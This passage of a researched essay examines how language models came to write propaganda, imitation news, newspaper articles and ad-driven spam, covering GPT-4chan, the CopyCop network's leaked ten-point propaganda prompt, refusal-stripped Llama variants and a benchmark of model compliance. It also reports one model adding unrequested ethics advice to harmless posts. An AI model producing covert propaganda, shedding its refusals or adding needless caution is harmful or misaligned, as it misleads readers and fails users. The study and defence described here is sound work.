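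OpenAI gradually moved from requiring permission in advance to monitoring use afterwards. On 18 November 2021 it ended the waiting list and told new users not to generate campaign material, spam or disinformation (OpenAI, 2021). In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications.

By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Besides disinformation, the misuse included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had relied on long articles, but the limits had little effect on violations. It later thought that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk. OpenAI did not publish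 how many of the users it stopped were individuals, companies or governments, so it is unclear whether amateurs were responsible for most of the misuse.

### What individuals did

Three cases from these years became well known. Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, started a self-help blog in July 2020 under the name Adolos to prove that people would read text written by GPT-3. He had no access to the model, so a PhD student ran his prompts. Porr wrote each post's title and introduction, chose the best of several continuations and published it with very little editing. His first post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached the top of Hacker News, a forum where programmers share links. The blog had about 26,000 visits before he revealed on 3 August that GPT-3 had written it. A few commenters on Hacker News had already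 guessed, but other users voted their comments down.

TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) questioned how much this proved. The post received 198 points and 71 comments on Hacker News, but only one of the 22 discussion threads endorsed its argument. Most commenters discussed their own trouble being productive, and some debated the title, which Porr had written himself. His other posts drew few shares on Twitter, and many of the accounts that shared the successful one were bots that track popular Hacker News links. Porr's headline and an existing forum brought readers to the text GPT-3 had generated.

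TechTalks also suspected that Porr had edited more than he admitted, because one post refers to the blog's own history. This is weak evidence, as a language model could easily produce the phrase "since I've started this blog". By September, Porr (2020) was recommending automated copywriting to online marketers in *Nothing but Words*, the closest any of the three cases came to a gold rush.

The second case was a bot called thegentlemetre, which posted about once a minute on AskReddit, a question-and-answer forum with more than 30 million users. It ran for over a week until early October 2020, according to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020). The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* reported that it also posted on AskScience and that some of its posts received hundreds of upvotes. Most of its posts were harmless, but one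 described the Illuminati controlling governments. Another, answering a question for people who had once been suicidal, credited parents and teachers with keeping the writer alive. It received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies.

Users became suspicious because long answers sometimes appeared within a minute of a question. The writer Philip Winston thought the style resembled GPT-3's, and another user traced the answers to Philosopher AI, an app built on GPT-3. The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed this to Gizmodo and stopped the bot. Neither The Next Web nor Gizmodo identified the bot's operator or a motive. OpenAI's reviews covered developers and their applications, but this operator was using someone else's app.

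The third case, the 4chan model of 2022, is the only one of the three that involved training. Yannic Kilcher, a researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on more than three years of posts from /pol/, a 4chan board known for extreme content (AI Business, *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*). Ten bots then posted the output of the new model, GPT-4chan, on the board over two 24-hour periods. Fortune (2022) put their share at 10% of all posts there in that time.

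Some users accused the bots of being a government agent or a team of people. Others did not believe a bot was posting, because the replies did not sound like one. According to The Gradient, users eventually identified the bots by how often they posted. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) recounts that this took a few days, after which Kilcher adjusted the bots and sent them back. He revealed the prank in a video on 3 June 2022. He also released the model, but Hugging Face, the website that hosted it, took it down, and two Stanford professors led a public condemnation of the project.

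On both forums, the rate of posting raised more suspicion than the writing did, which is consistent with the tests of inexperienced readers. But the three cases may not be typical of amateurs, because Porr and Kilcher set out to attract attention and the Reddit bot was easy to notice. Someone earning money from machine-written articles would have had good reason to avoid publicity.

### Who trained the open models

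Kilcher could fine-tune GPT-J because volunteers had already trained it. In July 2020, the month of the forecast, a group of programmers and researchers who met online founded EleutherAI to make an open counterpart to GPT-3. They released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021. That June they released GPT-J, which had 6 billion, about one twenty-ninth as many as GPT-3. These models are the best evidence for the forecast's claim that amateurs would train similar models. However, Google donated the computing power, and the volunteers wanted to make research possible, not to sell advertising or write mock news.

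Larger models needed institutions to build them. More than a thousand researchers worked on BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in 2022 and trained on a French public supercomputer. At 352 gigabytes, the full model was too big for an ordinary computer. Willison, in *Simon Willison's Weblog*, described trying it in January 2023 over a network that divided the work among many machines.

In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Meta's researchers had found that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, and the smaller versions did not need a data centre. By 11 March, Willison (2023) had the smallest one running on a laptop, using software by the programmer Georgi Gerganov. Individuals did a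 great deal to adapt and distribute the model at this stage, but Meta had paid to train it.

Researchers at Stanford then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA for less than $600, using examples generated by an OpenAI model. OpenAI's current policy forbids customers from using its models' output to train substitutes for those models.

Goldstein and colleagues had left open whether many organisations would invest in language models. Technology companies did invest, and several made their models free to download. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and allowed most commercial uses, and the French company Mistral, Google, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also published open models. Amateurs can fine-tune these models, and many people share their own versions online. The forecast was right that people outside the big laboratories would train models, but wrong to suggest that the technology's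 spread would depend on them.

### CopyCop

The strongest evidence of open models in propaganda concerns CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites that carries much of the material of Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. Some of the sites posed as well-known French outlets, including Le Monde and Ouest-France. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles that 84 of the sites published between December 2024 and December 2025. They worked from lists disclosed by VIGINUM, the French government service that monitors foreign interference online, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future. Because sites were disappearing during the work, the researchers could collect only what was still online, and the articles are not a random sample.

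The researchers used a language model to search the articles for instructions or remarks that the writing model had left in the text. They found these in 238 articles, about 9% of the collection, on 50 of the 84 sites.

Of these articles, 115 contained the model's comments on its task, such as a note that the original story did not mention President Macron. Another 81, most of them on one site, contained its descriptions of itself, for example as an expert with over 30 years of experience. The remaining 42 contained stray English, which is weaker evidence, since one example, an invitation to subscribe by email, could have come from the website's own software. Nobody checked the counts against human readings, and Icard and colleagues treat them as approximate.

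The most revealing find was at the end of an article about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The model had added a report on how it had followed ten instructions:

1. Extract the article from the source page.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Change the wording but keep the substance and the people.
4. Do not mention other media.
5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn President Zelensky of Ukraine.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
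8. Stress France's economic problems if the original mentions them.
9. Write positively about President Putin.
10. Add nobody who is not in the original.

The source did not mention the French economy, so the model marked the eighth instruction as not applicable, but it wrote that it had subtly worked in some economic criticism anyway. Anyone who had read the article to the end would have removed this list, so whoever ran these sites seems to have skipped much of the work of checking the output.

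Icard and colleagues could not tell from one checklist how the other articles were made, so they looked for its likely effects across the collection. They compared the CopyCop articles with 2,385 articles by human journalists, supplied by the newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France. Nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. On average, 11% of the sentences in a CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in a newspaper article. The CopyCop articles were also more negative and became more so towards the end.

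The instructions would produce these differences, but human propagandists also recycle material and quote few sources. The leaked remarks are much better evidence of machine writing.

### Tracing the text to a model

Insikt Group had concluded that CopyCop's operators ran models from Meta's Llama 3 family on their own computers. Icard and colleagues tested this with a method called RAIDAR. It assumes that when a language model has to rewrite a text, it changes machine-written text less than human writing, because machine-written text already contains the patterns that the model favours. The researchers measured the similarity between an original $t_1$ and its rewrite $t_2$ as

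$$s(t_1,t_2) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{lev}(t_1,t_2)}{\max(|t_1|,|t_2|)}$$

Here $\mathrm{lev}$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and $|t_1|$ and $|t_2|$ are their lengths. If both texts have 2,000 characters and turning one into the other takes at least 600 changes, the similarity is 0.7.

Seven models each rewrote the CopyCop articles and the newspaper articles, using seven prompts. Three were the Llama 3 models that Insikt Group considered most likely to have written the CopyCop articles, and nobody suspected the other four. If a Llama 3 model had written the CopyCop articles, the three Llama models should have changed them less than they changed the newspaper articles.

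The suspected models changed the CopyCop articles less than the newspaper ones, but so did two models that were not suspected, Mistral and its derivative Zephyr. The difference was largest for Mistral. Google's Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference.

The test therefore supports Insikt Group's conclusion only loosely. The result is compatible with the use of Llama 3, Mistral or both, and the test can't identify a model that the researchers left out. The collections were large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but the effect was small. Differences between models in the size of the gap between the collections accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores that other factors left unexplained.

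The two collections also differ in more than authorship, and repetitive propaganda might need less rewriting whether a person or a model wrote it. A stronger test would add French propaganda written by people, and articles the researchers generated with each model from the same ten instructions. They could then see how often the method picked the right model.

Two of the three models that Insikt Group suspected were versions of Llama 3 that accounts other than Meta's had modified to stop them refusing requests. If Insikt Group is right, outsiders did help to train the models, though in a way the forecast did not describe. They adapted a company's model and gave it away, and a professional influence operation used it.

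### Small models and refusals

The models CopyCop is suspected of using are small enough to run on a good home computer. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether such models could keep up a political persona. Four models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, each played eight personas from far left to far right. They replied to 180 discussions from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where users invite others to change their minds. For each discussion, every model replied as each persona once to the original post and once to the comment that had persuaded the original poster, producing 11,520 replies in total.

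The persona affected the replies more than the choice of model did. When the models had to answer a counter-argument, they kept more strictly to the persona's ideology and wrote more extreme content. Olejnik concluded that both large and small groups could now fully automate the production of propaganda.

The experiment shows only that an individual with a suitable computer can produce political replies in several voices without using a hosted service. A language model graded all the replies, and it came from the same family as one of the four models tested. No person judged whether the replies were convincing, and the system had no accounts or readers. Olejnik also suggests that investigators could use the models' consistency to detect such operations, because an account whose style and views never vary may be automated.

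A model's own refusals could still hinder amateurs who don't know how to modify it. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. It counted a model as complying if its post kept the claim at full strength or made it worse. It repeated the test with 50 uncontroversial political facts and 50 well-supported claims critical of China. The table gives compliance rates for eight of the models.

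| Model | State-backed claims | Uncontroversial facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 78% | 97% | 97% |
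| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 96% | 98% |

A low rate in the first column does not always mean that a model recognises propaganda. Claude Haiku 4.5 was cautious about political posts in general and added advice on journalistic ethics to harmless ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with most requests involving state-backed claims but few involving claims critical of China, which looks like censorship. GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post but toned down the claim in 35% of cases. The Ministral models often invented details that made the claim worse.

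The Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini models in the table are hosted, and Llama, Gemma and Ministral are open. The hosted models were more resistant on average, but Gemini and Llama scored almost the same, so hosting alone does not make a model refuse. The open models' scores apply only to the versions their makers released.

Quelle and colleagues used only English prompts, so the models are probably less safe in other languages than the results suggest. Their automatic judge agreed with human ratings on compliance 92.3% of the time. They measured whether the models complied with requests to write propaganda and did not study whether the posts would persuade anyone.

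### Whether closing accounts still limits misuse

A host's other defence is to close accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* partly credits earlier reports by social media platforms and independent researchers with helping it find such accounts. Detection can be slow without outside help. A spam tool called AkiraBot used an OpenAI model to write messages for 80,000 websites and went unnoticed for four months. OpenAI closed the account after the security firm SentinelOne reported it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*.

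Operators who lose access can also return or switch to other models. In June 2025, OpenAI listed an operation called Storm-2035 under "Recidivist Influence Activity". Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reported that a Chinese law-enforcement campaign against the Japanese prime minister, which OpenAI exposed in February 2026, also lost an account. But some Chinese operators run models on their own computers, where OpenAI cannot cut them off.

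Olejnik argues that covert operators cannot safely depend on another company's servers, so defenders should concentrate on detecting campaigns instead of restricting access to models. But many propagandists still use ChatGPT, and closing their accounts at least deprives them of a convenient tool. The investigation that leads to a closure can also reveal an operation's prompts. Researchers studying CopyCop learned its prompts only because the operators were careless, and they had to infer which model it used from the finished articles.

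Account closures probably hinder people who want an easy tool, but do much less to stop operators willing to download a model. The number of closed accounts is not enough to confirm this, because it does not show what the operators did next. In 2022 OpenAI was considering whether to publish statistics on misuse, but its reports on influence operations have mainly described individual cases. The most useful figures would be the time between an account's first misuse and its closure, the amount of text it produced in that time, and the share of operators who returned.

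A social media platform would have to supply the rest of the evidence, because it can see whether an operation publishes less after losing its accounts with the host. Suppose an operation goes from 100 posts a day to 70 after a closure, while a similar operation that kept its access goes from 100 to 90. The closure then prevented about 20 posts a day. If the first operation is back at 90 a month later, with text typical of a different model, the closure reduced its output for a month.

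## How much imitation news is machine-written

"Mock news" in the July 2020 forecast could mean parody, which readers are supposed to recognize, or imitation news sites, which are meant to pass as real. Some people run imitation sites for money and others, such as CopyCop's operators, for a cause. The owner of a site that carries advertisements needs visitors, whatever they believe, while a propagandist may be satisfied if one well-known person repeats a story.

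Brown Brothers Media, an example of the commercial kind, bought struggling news sites and turned them into AI-powered content farms. It stopped publishing in September 2026 after an investigation by the magazine Futurism, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes an example of the political kind, in which sites of unknown origin posed as local outlets in key US House races. People can also write such articles by hand, so an imitation site supports the forecast only if there is evidence that a machine wrote its text.

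The best-known counts come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. It lists only sites that do not disclose their use of AI and that an average reader could take for the work of human writers, which excludes openly labelled AI parody. The counts therefore do not show whether amateurs took up machine-written satire, and that part of the forecast remains an open question.

### Counting sites

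NewsGuard first counted AI-generated news sites in April 2023 and found 49, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. NewsGuard's analysts used several search engines and a media-monitoring service to search for phrases that chatbots often produce, then used text-classification software to check that AI had written most or all of each site. MediaPost's *AI-Generated News Sites More Than Double* reported that the count rose to 125 within weeks. It had reached 1,121 by 11 November 2024, according to *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024). By March 2026 it was 3,006, in 16 languages.

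Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, give four criteria for the list:

1. There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the site's content.
2. There is strong evidence that nobody exercises significant oversight before publication. Chatbot error messages left in many articles would be an example.
3. The site's name, layout or other content could lead an average reader to assume that people wrote it.
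4. The site does not clearly disclose that AI produces its content.

In March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced a new system for finding sites, in which Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI text, picks out candidates and analysts remove the false positives. The announcement lists only three criteria, omitting the one about oversight, so a site with a careful editor might now qualify.

NewsGuard's list grew by 1,885 sites between November 2024 and March 2026, or about 118 a month, but NewsGuard put the current rate at 300 to 500 a month. New sites may well be appearing faster, but a detector can also find older sites whose owners had deleted the error messages. The published totals do not separate the two.

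NewsGuard's list is certainly incomplete. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for all languages. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, writes that Manach began in early 2024, when Google's alert service kept sending him to unfamiliar sites whose journalists turned out not to exist. The articles on these sites were translated from outlets such as Politico or paraphrased from real journalists' work. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites, with dozens each, so the number of people in this business is much smaller than the number of sites.

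NewsGuard has linked 358 of the 3,006 sites on its list, about 12%, to the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516. Many of the others earn their money from automated advertising, but the commercial and political sites can supply each other with material. One listed site, CitizenWatchReport, published a false claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and then large American social media accounts did too.

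The number of sites is a poor measure of how many people read them, because a site with no visitors counts as much as one with a million. O'Connor wrote that the odds are better than even that a website claiming to cover local news is fake. A reader would face those odds only by choosing a local news site at random, but people reach sites through habit, links and search results.

### The share of articles

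*Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) measured articles instead of sites. It covered 15.46 million English-language articles from 3,074 news websites, published between 1 January 2022 and 1 May 2023. Of these sites, 2,015 were mainstream. The other 1,059 had been labelled unreliable by Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources, or by earlier researchers. The paper calls these misinformation sites, though not every article on them is false.

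Hanley and Durumeric trained a language model to tell human-written articles from machine-written ones. The machine-written training examples came from 19 text generators and included articles that other software had partly rewritten or paraphrased, so that the detector would still catch lightly reworded text. At its normal setting, it wrongly flagged 5.8% of 10,000 human-written articles from 2015. They raised the threshold for flagging an article until it flagged only 1% of them, but it then caught only 64% of news articles that ChatGPT had rewritten.

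An error rate of 1% sounds low, but the shares they measured were hardly larger. In January 2022 the detector flagged 0.88% of articles on mainstream sites and 0.39% on misinformation sites, and false alarms could account for all of them. By May 2023 the figures were 1.39% and 2.22%. The change is more informative than either level. If $p$ is the true share of machine-written articles, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of human articles that it wrongly flags, the measured share is

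$$m = sp + f(1-p)$$

As long as $s$ and $f$ stay the same, a change in the measured share corresponds to a true change of

$$\Delta p = \frac{\Delta m}{s-f}$$

The measured share of machine-written articles on misinformation sites rose by 1.83 percentage points. If the new articles were all as hard to detect as ChatGPT's rewrites, the true rise was 1.83 / (0.64 − 0.01), or about 2.9 points, which is still a small part of what these sites published.

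A cruder check by Hanley and Durumeric supports the same conclusion. They searched for articles containing phrases such as "as an AI language model" and found none at the beginning of 2022 but nearly six a day by the end of April 2023. Some of these were probably reports about ChatGPT, since the technology site The Register was among the main sources.

To estimate the effect of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, they projected the earlier trend forward and measured how far the actual share rose above it. The table gives this increase in percentage points, with sites grouped by popularity rank among all websites.

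| Popularity rank | Misinformation sites | Mainstream sites |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 0.50 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Top 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.41 | 0.007 (not significant) |
| 1 million to 10 million | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| Below 10 million | 1.68 | 0.79 |

The least popular sites of both kinds changed most. Large mainstream outlets hardly changed, partly because some already used automation. Bloomberg had used a program called Cyborg for nearly a third of its articles in 2019, and other outlets had automated reports on earthquakes and minor-league baseball. One of the Reuters articles the detector flagged was a routine report on share prices. An article counted as machine-written in these data may therefore have been produced without a language model.

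Hanley and Durumeric worked from existing lists of misinformation sites, so they largely missed sites that appeared after ChatGPT's release, which are the ones NewsGuard looks for. Their data also end five months after that release. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period with a smaller sample, more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024. It counted an article as fully AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors flagged it. Among local news outlets, the share of such articles was ten times as high after ChatGPT's release as before. Here too, some of the flagged items from broadcasters and radio stations appeared to be templates for weather forecasts or subscription offers.

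### One propaganda site before and after

These surveys show that machine-written articles became more common, but not what changed for the people running a site when they used a language model. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines this question at DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. The site's everyday articles probably served as a backdrop for a dozen or so entirely fabricated stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine.

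Until September 2023, DC Weekly copied its articles word for word from other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the original site's name with its own. The copying stopped on 20 September. Searches for phrases from the new articles found no matches, but they contained the same facts, quotations and pictures as other outlets' stories from that day. One of the first still contained a notice that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model".

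Wack and his colleagues downloaded a nearly complete archive of DC Weekly before the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period earlier that year. The researchers used that period for comparison because output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, which would have exaggerated the increase.

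The cause of this growth is not obvious, because the operators had been copying articles, which already took very little work, so the model did not replace writers. It may have saved time elsewhere, since notes left in the articles show that it also scored possible source stories for importance. It gave a score of 75 to one story about alleged abuses at the US tax authority. Rewriting also produced text that a search engine would not trace to its source. DiResta had predicted in 2020 that language models would remove the clue left by matching text.

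The range of sources also widened. The model could translate Russian state media into English and give a slant to reports from outlets that lacked one, so the operators no longer depended on a few partisan sites. To measure the range of topics, Wack and his colleagues had software estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

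where $p_i$ is the share of topic $i$. An article on a single topic scores zero, and one spread over many topics scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. However, this is an average of scores for individual articles, so it shows that each article mixed more topics. A site with 28 single-topic articles, each about something different, would score zero. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site as a whole became more varied.

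A separate classifier found much more coverage of guns and crime after the switch, and less domestic American news. Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks later, on 7 October, but the increase in guns and crime remained when the researchers allowed for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

For the survey, the researchers chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but chance could explain the difference, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods. The older articles came from other outlets, so the survey compared GPT-3's rewriting with published partisan journalism rather than with the operators' own writing.

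Studies like this are rare because researchers need to know when a site adopted a language model and have a full archive from before and after. Most operators don't announce the date, and many imitation sites have used language models from the start, so they have no earlier period to compare. DC Weekly switched from copied text to new text unusually abruptly, and its operators were careless.

Even so, the design cannot show that the model caused every change on 20 September. The site might have gained staff or money at the same time, and the quiet two months beforehand could mean that its operators were reorganising. The study covered only one site, so it had no comparison with a similar site that kept copying. It also measured what DC Weekly published and how paid respondents reacted, not how many people read the articles.

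### "Researched journalism" in newspapers

American newspapers now publish machine-written text as reporting, which meets the test for "researched journalism". Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and about 4% as a mixture of human and machine writing, 9.1% in total.

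Some of the study's co-authors work for Pangram's maker, including its chief executive, but independent researchers found that the detector wrongly flagged just 0.08% of human texts. Russell and colleagues also tested it on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone used chatbots, and it flagged five. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged newspaper articles would be false alarms, a much safer margin than Hanley and Durumeric had.

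The detector flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Weather reports had the highest share of any subject, and the share among articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, was 31%. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces, compared with 0.7% of articles in general. Most writers of the flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors, such as politicians and company executives, rather than regular columnists.

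A flagged article may still rest on real reporting, especially if a journalist used a chatbot only to polish the prose. The researchers checked 100 articles labelled as AI-generated and 100 labelled as human. They found at least one invented or wrong claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a misdated event, in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human ones. In a sample of 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, only seven authors told readers that they had used AI.

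One newspaper in the sample, the Argonaut, fits the forecast better than the rest. All its articles were AI-generated and carried the bylines of AI personas. Most of the other papers are established businesses whose own staff started using AI, rather than amateurs rushing to use it.

### A freelance writer who may not exist

An outsider can also sell machine-written journalism to a real publication. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, found for the trade publication Press Gazette that at least six British and American outlets had published articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard from April 2025. Wired ran a feature about couples who married inside games such as Minecraft, and Index on Censorship ran one about journalists in Guatemala. Most of the stories quoted people whom Press Gazette could not trace, such as Jessica Hu, supposedly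 a Chicago wedding officiant who specialised in online ceremonies. Blanchard used the published articles as references when approaching new editors.

Jacob Furedi, who edits the magazine Dispatch, exposed the scheme in August. Blanchard had offered him a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado that had become a secret training ground for death investigators. The story would have suited his magazine well, but he could find no such town. Blanchard replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and mentioned public records requests, but ignored Furedi when he asked to see them. Furedi then alerted Press Gazette. Tobitt later reported in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that more editors had received pitches from Blanchard.

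Wired had already removed its article in May, after Blanchard failed to provide the details its payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the text through two AI detectors, and both rated it as likely human-written, according to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*. Either the detectors were wrong or a person wrote more of the article than the editors later assumed. The invented town and untraceable sources are stronger evidence of fraud than the prose is.

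Naked Politics, a British site for young people, paid Blanchard £75, and Blanchard asked for £500 for the Gravemont story. Wired's long features start at around $2,500, though it is unclear whether Blanchard's article would have earned that much. Money seems the most likely motive, whereas states create false bylines to spread their views. Blanchard may therefore resemble the talented amateur in the forecast, but nobody has established who used the name, or whether it was one person.

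It is hard to say how common this is, because only writers who get caught become known. Furedi said he receives quite a lot of pitches that ChatGPT has clearly written, and ignores them. Blanchard's pitch got his attention only because the story sounded so good.

### Published pages and actual readers

The newspaper figures support the forecast of wide use better than the site counts do. Russell and colleagues found at least some AI text under the names of 1,453 writers at many different papers, about 4% of the writers in their sample. Nine per cent of newspaper articles is also a sizeable share of one kind of text.

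The web as a whole has changed even more. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 2019 to August 2026. They used two AI-text detectors and corrected for errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 in 2023 and 2024. The sample includes pages of every kind, from dog-walking services to government offices, so the figure does not measure AI use in news specifically.

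Visokay and colleagues found the same pattern as the studies of news. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked ones. The two least-linked groups of sites accounted for nearly four fifths of the growth. If people mostly read the well-connected part of the web, they see less AI text than a count of pages suggests. The share of reading that is machine-written is

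$$R = \frac{\sum_i v_i a_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

where $v_i$ is the number of times people read page $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if a machine wrote it and 0 if not. A count of pages treats every $v_i$ as equal. For American newspapers, suppose that papers with a circulation above 100,000 receive 90% of all article views, and that their readers are as likely to open a machine-written article as any other. Then $R$ is 0.9 × 1.7% + 0.1 × 9.3%, or about 2.5%, instead of 9.1%. The 90% is invented, but it shows how much the answer depends on readership.

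Requests for advertisements are one indirect sign of what people read. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, reported that monthly ad requests from low-quality AI pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. A page typically sends them when it loads, so traffic probably increased. But one visit can produce several requests, and automated programs visit pages too, so the number of people could be far smaller than the number of requests.

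Hanley and Durumeric studied links to news articles on Reddit. Among links to mainstream sites, the share that led to machine-written articles rose from 1.26% in January 2022 to 1.43% in March 2023, a much smaller rise than on the sites themselves. Machine-written articles also drew about six fewer comments, on average, than human-written articles from the same site. The comparison for misinformation sites is based on only 209 machine-written articles, and most readers don't comment.

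None of this measures $R$ for news. The browsing study of the 2024 election came closest, because it recorded what people visited. But it counted only visits to untrustworthy AI-generated sites, which left out AI text in ordinary newspapers. To measure $R$, researchers would need to save the text of every news page that a representative group of people opens, run a detector on it and record how long each person stays on each page.

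## Sponsored articles, advertising and search spam

Few people in 2020 worried that language models would write advertisements, but businesses began selling text written by GPT-3 within months of the API's launch, including product descriptions for shops. Other people later used similar models to fill websites that exist only to carry advertisements.

### Copywriting services

Snazzy, one of the earliest services, generated Google ads, taglines and landing pages (the pages that ads link to). Copysmith and Copy.ai offered templates for ads and blog posts. Search Engine Land told marketers that GPT-3 was not ready to take over their writing but could give them ideas. By March 2021, Copy.ai had raised $2.9 million from investors (*GPT-3-Powered Business Writing Assistant Copy.AI Raises $2.9M*, 2021). That August, Marketing Brew (2021) entered its own name and a seven-word description into Copy.ai,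 which produced a plausible paragraph promising both "provocative ideas" and "provocative insights".

OpenAI's rules helped to direct developers towards this work. Copy.ai's co-founder Chris Lu recalled in Sacra's *Copy.ai's shift from short-form to workflows* that OpenAI at the time let only trusted customers generate search articles in bulk, but was open to short texts. A headline or product description is cheap to generate and easy for a person to check.

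The business grew quickly. Sacra's *Jasper* put annual revenue at $72 million for Jasper, formerly called Jarvis. Sacra also estimated that Jasper and Copy.ai kept about 60% of their revenue after direct costs, and counted more than 50 text and image start-ups launched within 18 months. Copy.ai had 16 million users by February 2024, according to Contrary Research's *Copy.ai*, though such totals usually include people who sign up and never return.

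This resembles the "creative gold rush" in the July 2020 forecast more closely than anything in mock news does. Some of these companies fine-tuned GPT-3, which counts as training under the test used here. But they had investors and paying customers, so they were not amateurs.

Most of this use was ordinary. A shop that describes its shoes with Copy.ai does what it might have paid a copywriter to do, and customers know that the shop wants to sell them shoes. Businesses deceive people when they invent a reviewer, disguise an advertisement as independent advice or publish thousands of useless pages to attract search traffic. The forecast about advertising covers both honest and dishonest uses, and it had come true by 2021.

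### How a content farm earns money

Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, described a network of more than 200 websites, which they named AutoBait. The operation left its instructions in the sites' code, where anyone could read them. All three work for DoubleVerify, which sells advertisers tools for avoiding such sites.

Many of the operators' web addresses had belonged to legitimate sites whose owners let the registration lapse, including one connected to a financial blogger who had died. An old address can come with existing visitors and a history that search engines recognise, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026).

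To make an article, software inserted a title and a slide count into a standard prompt. The prompt required a headline of four to seven words for each slide, such as "A sore that won't heal", followed by 50 to 70 emotional words. The most shocking slides had to come first. Another prompt produced pictures meant to look like casual phone photographs. Each slide cost about four cents, the price of using the image model, so an article with 56 slides cost $2.24.

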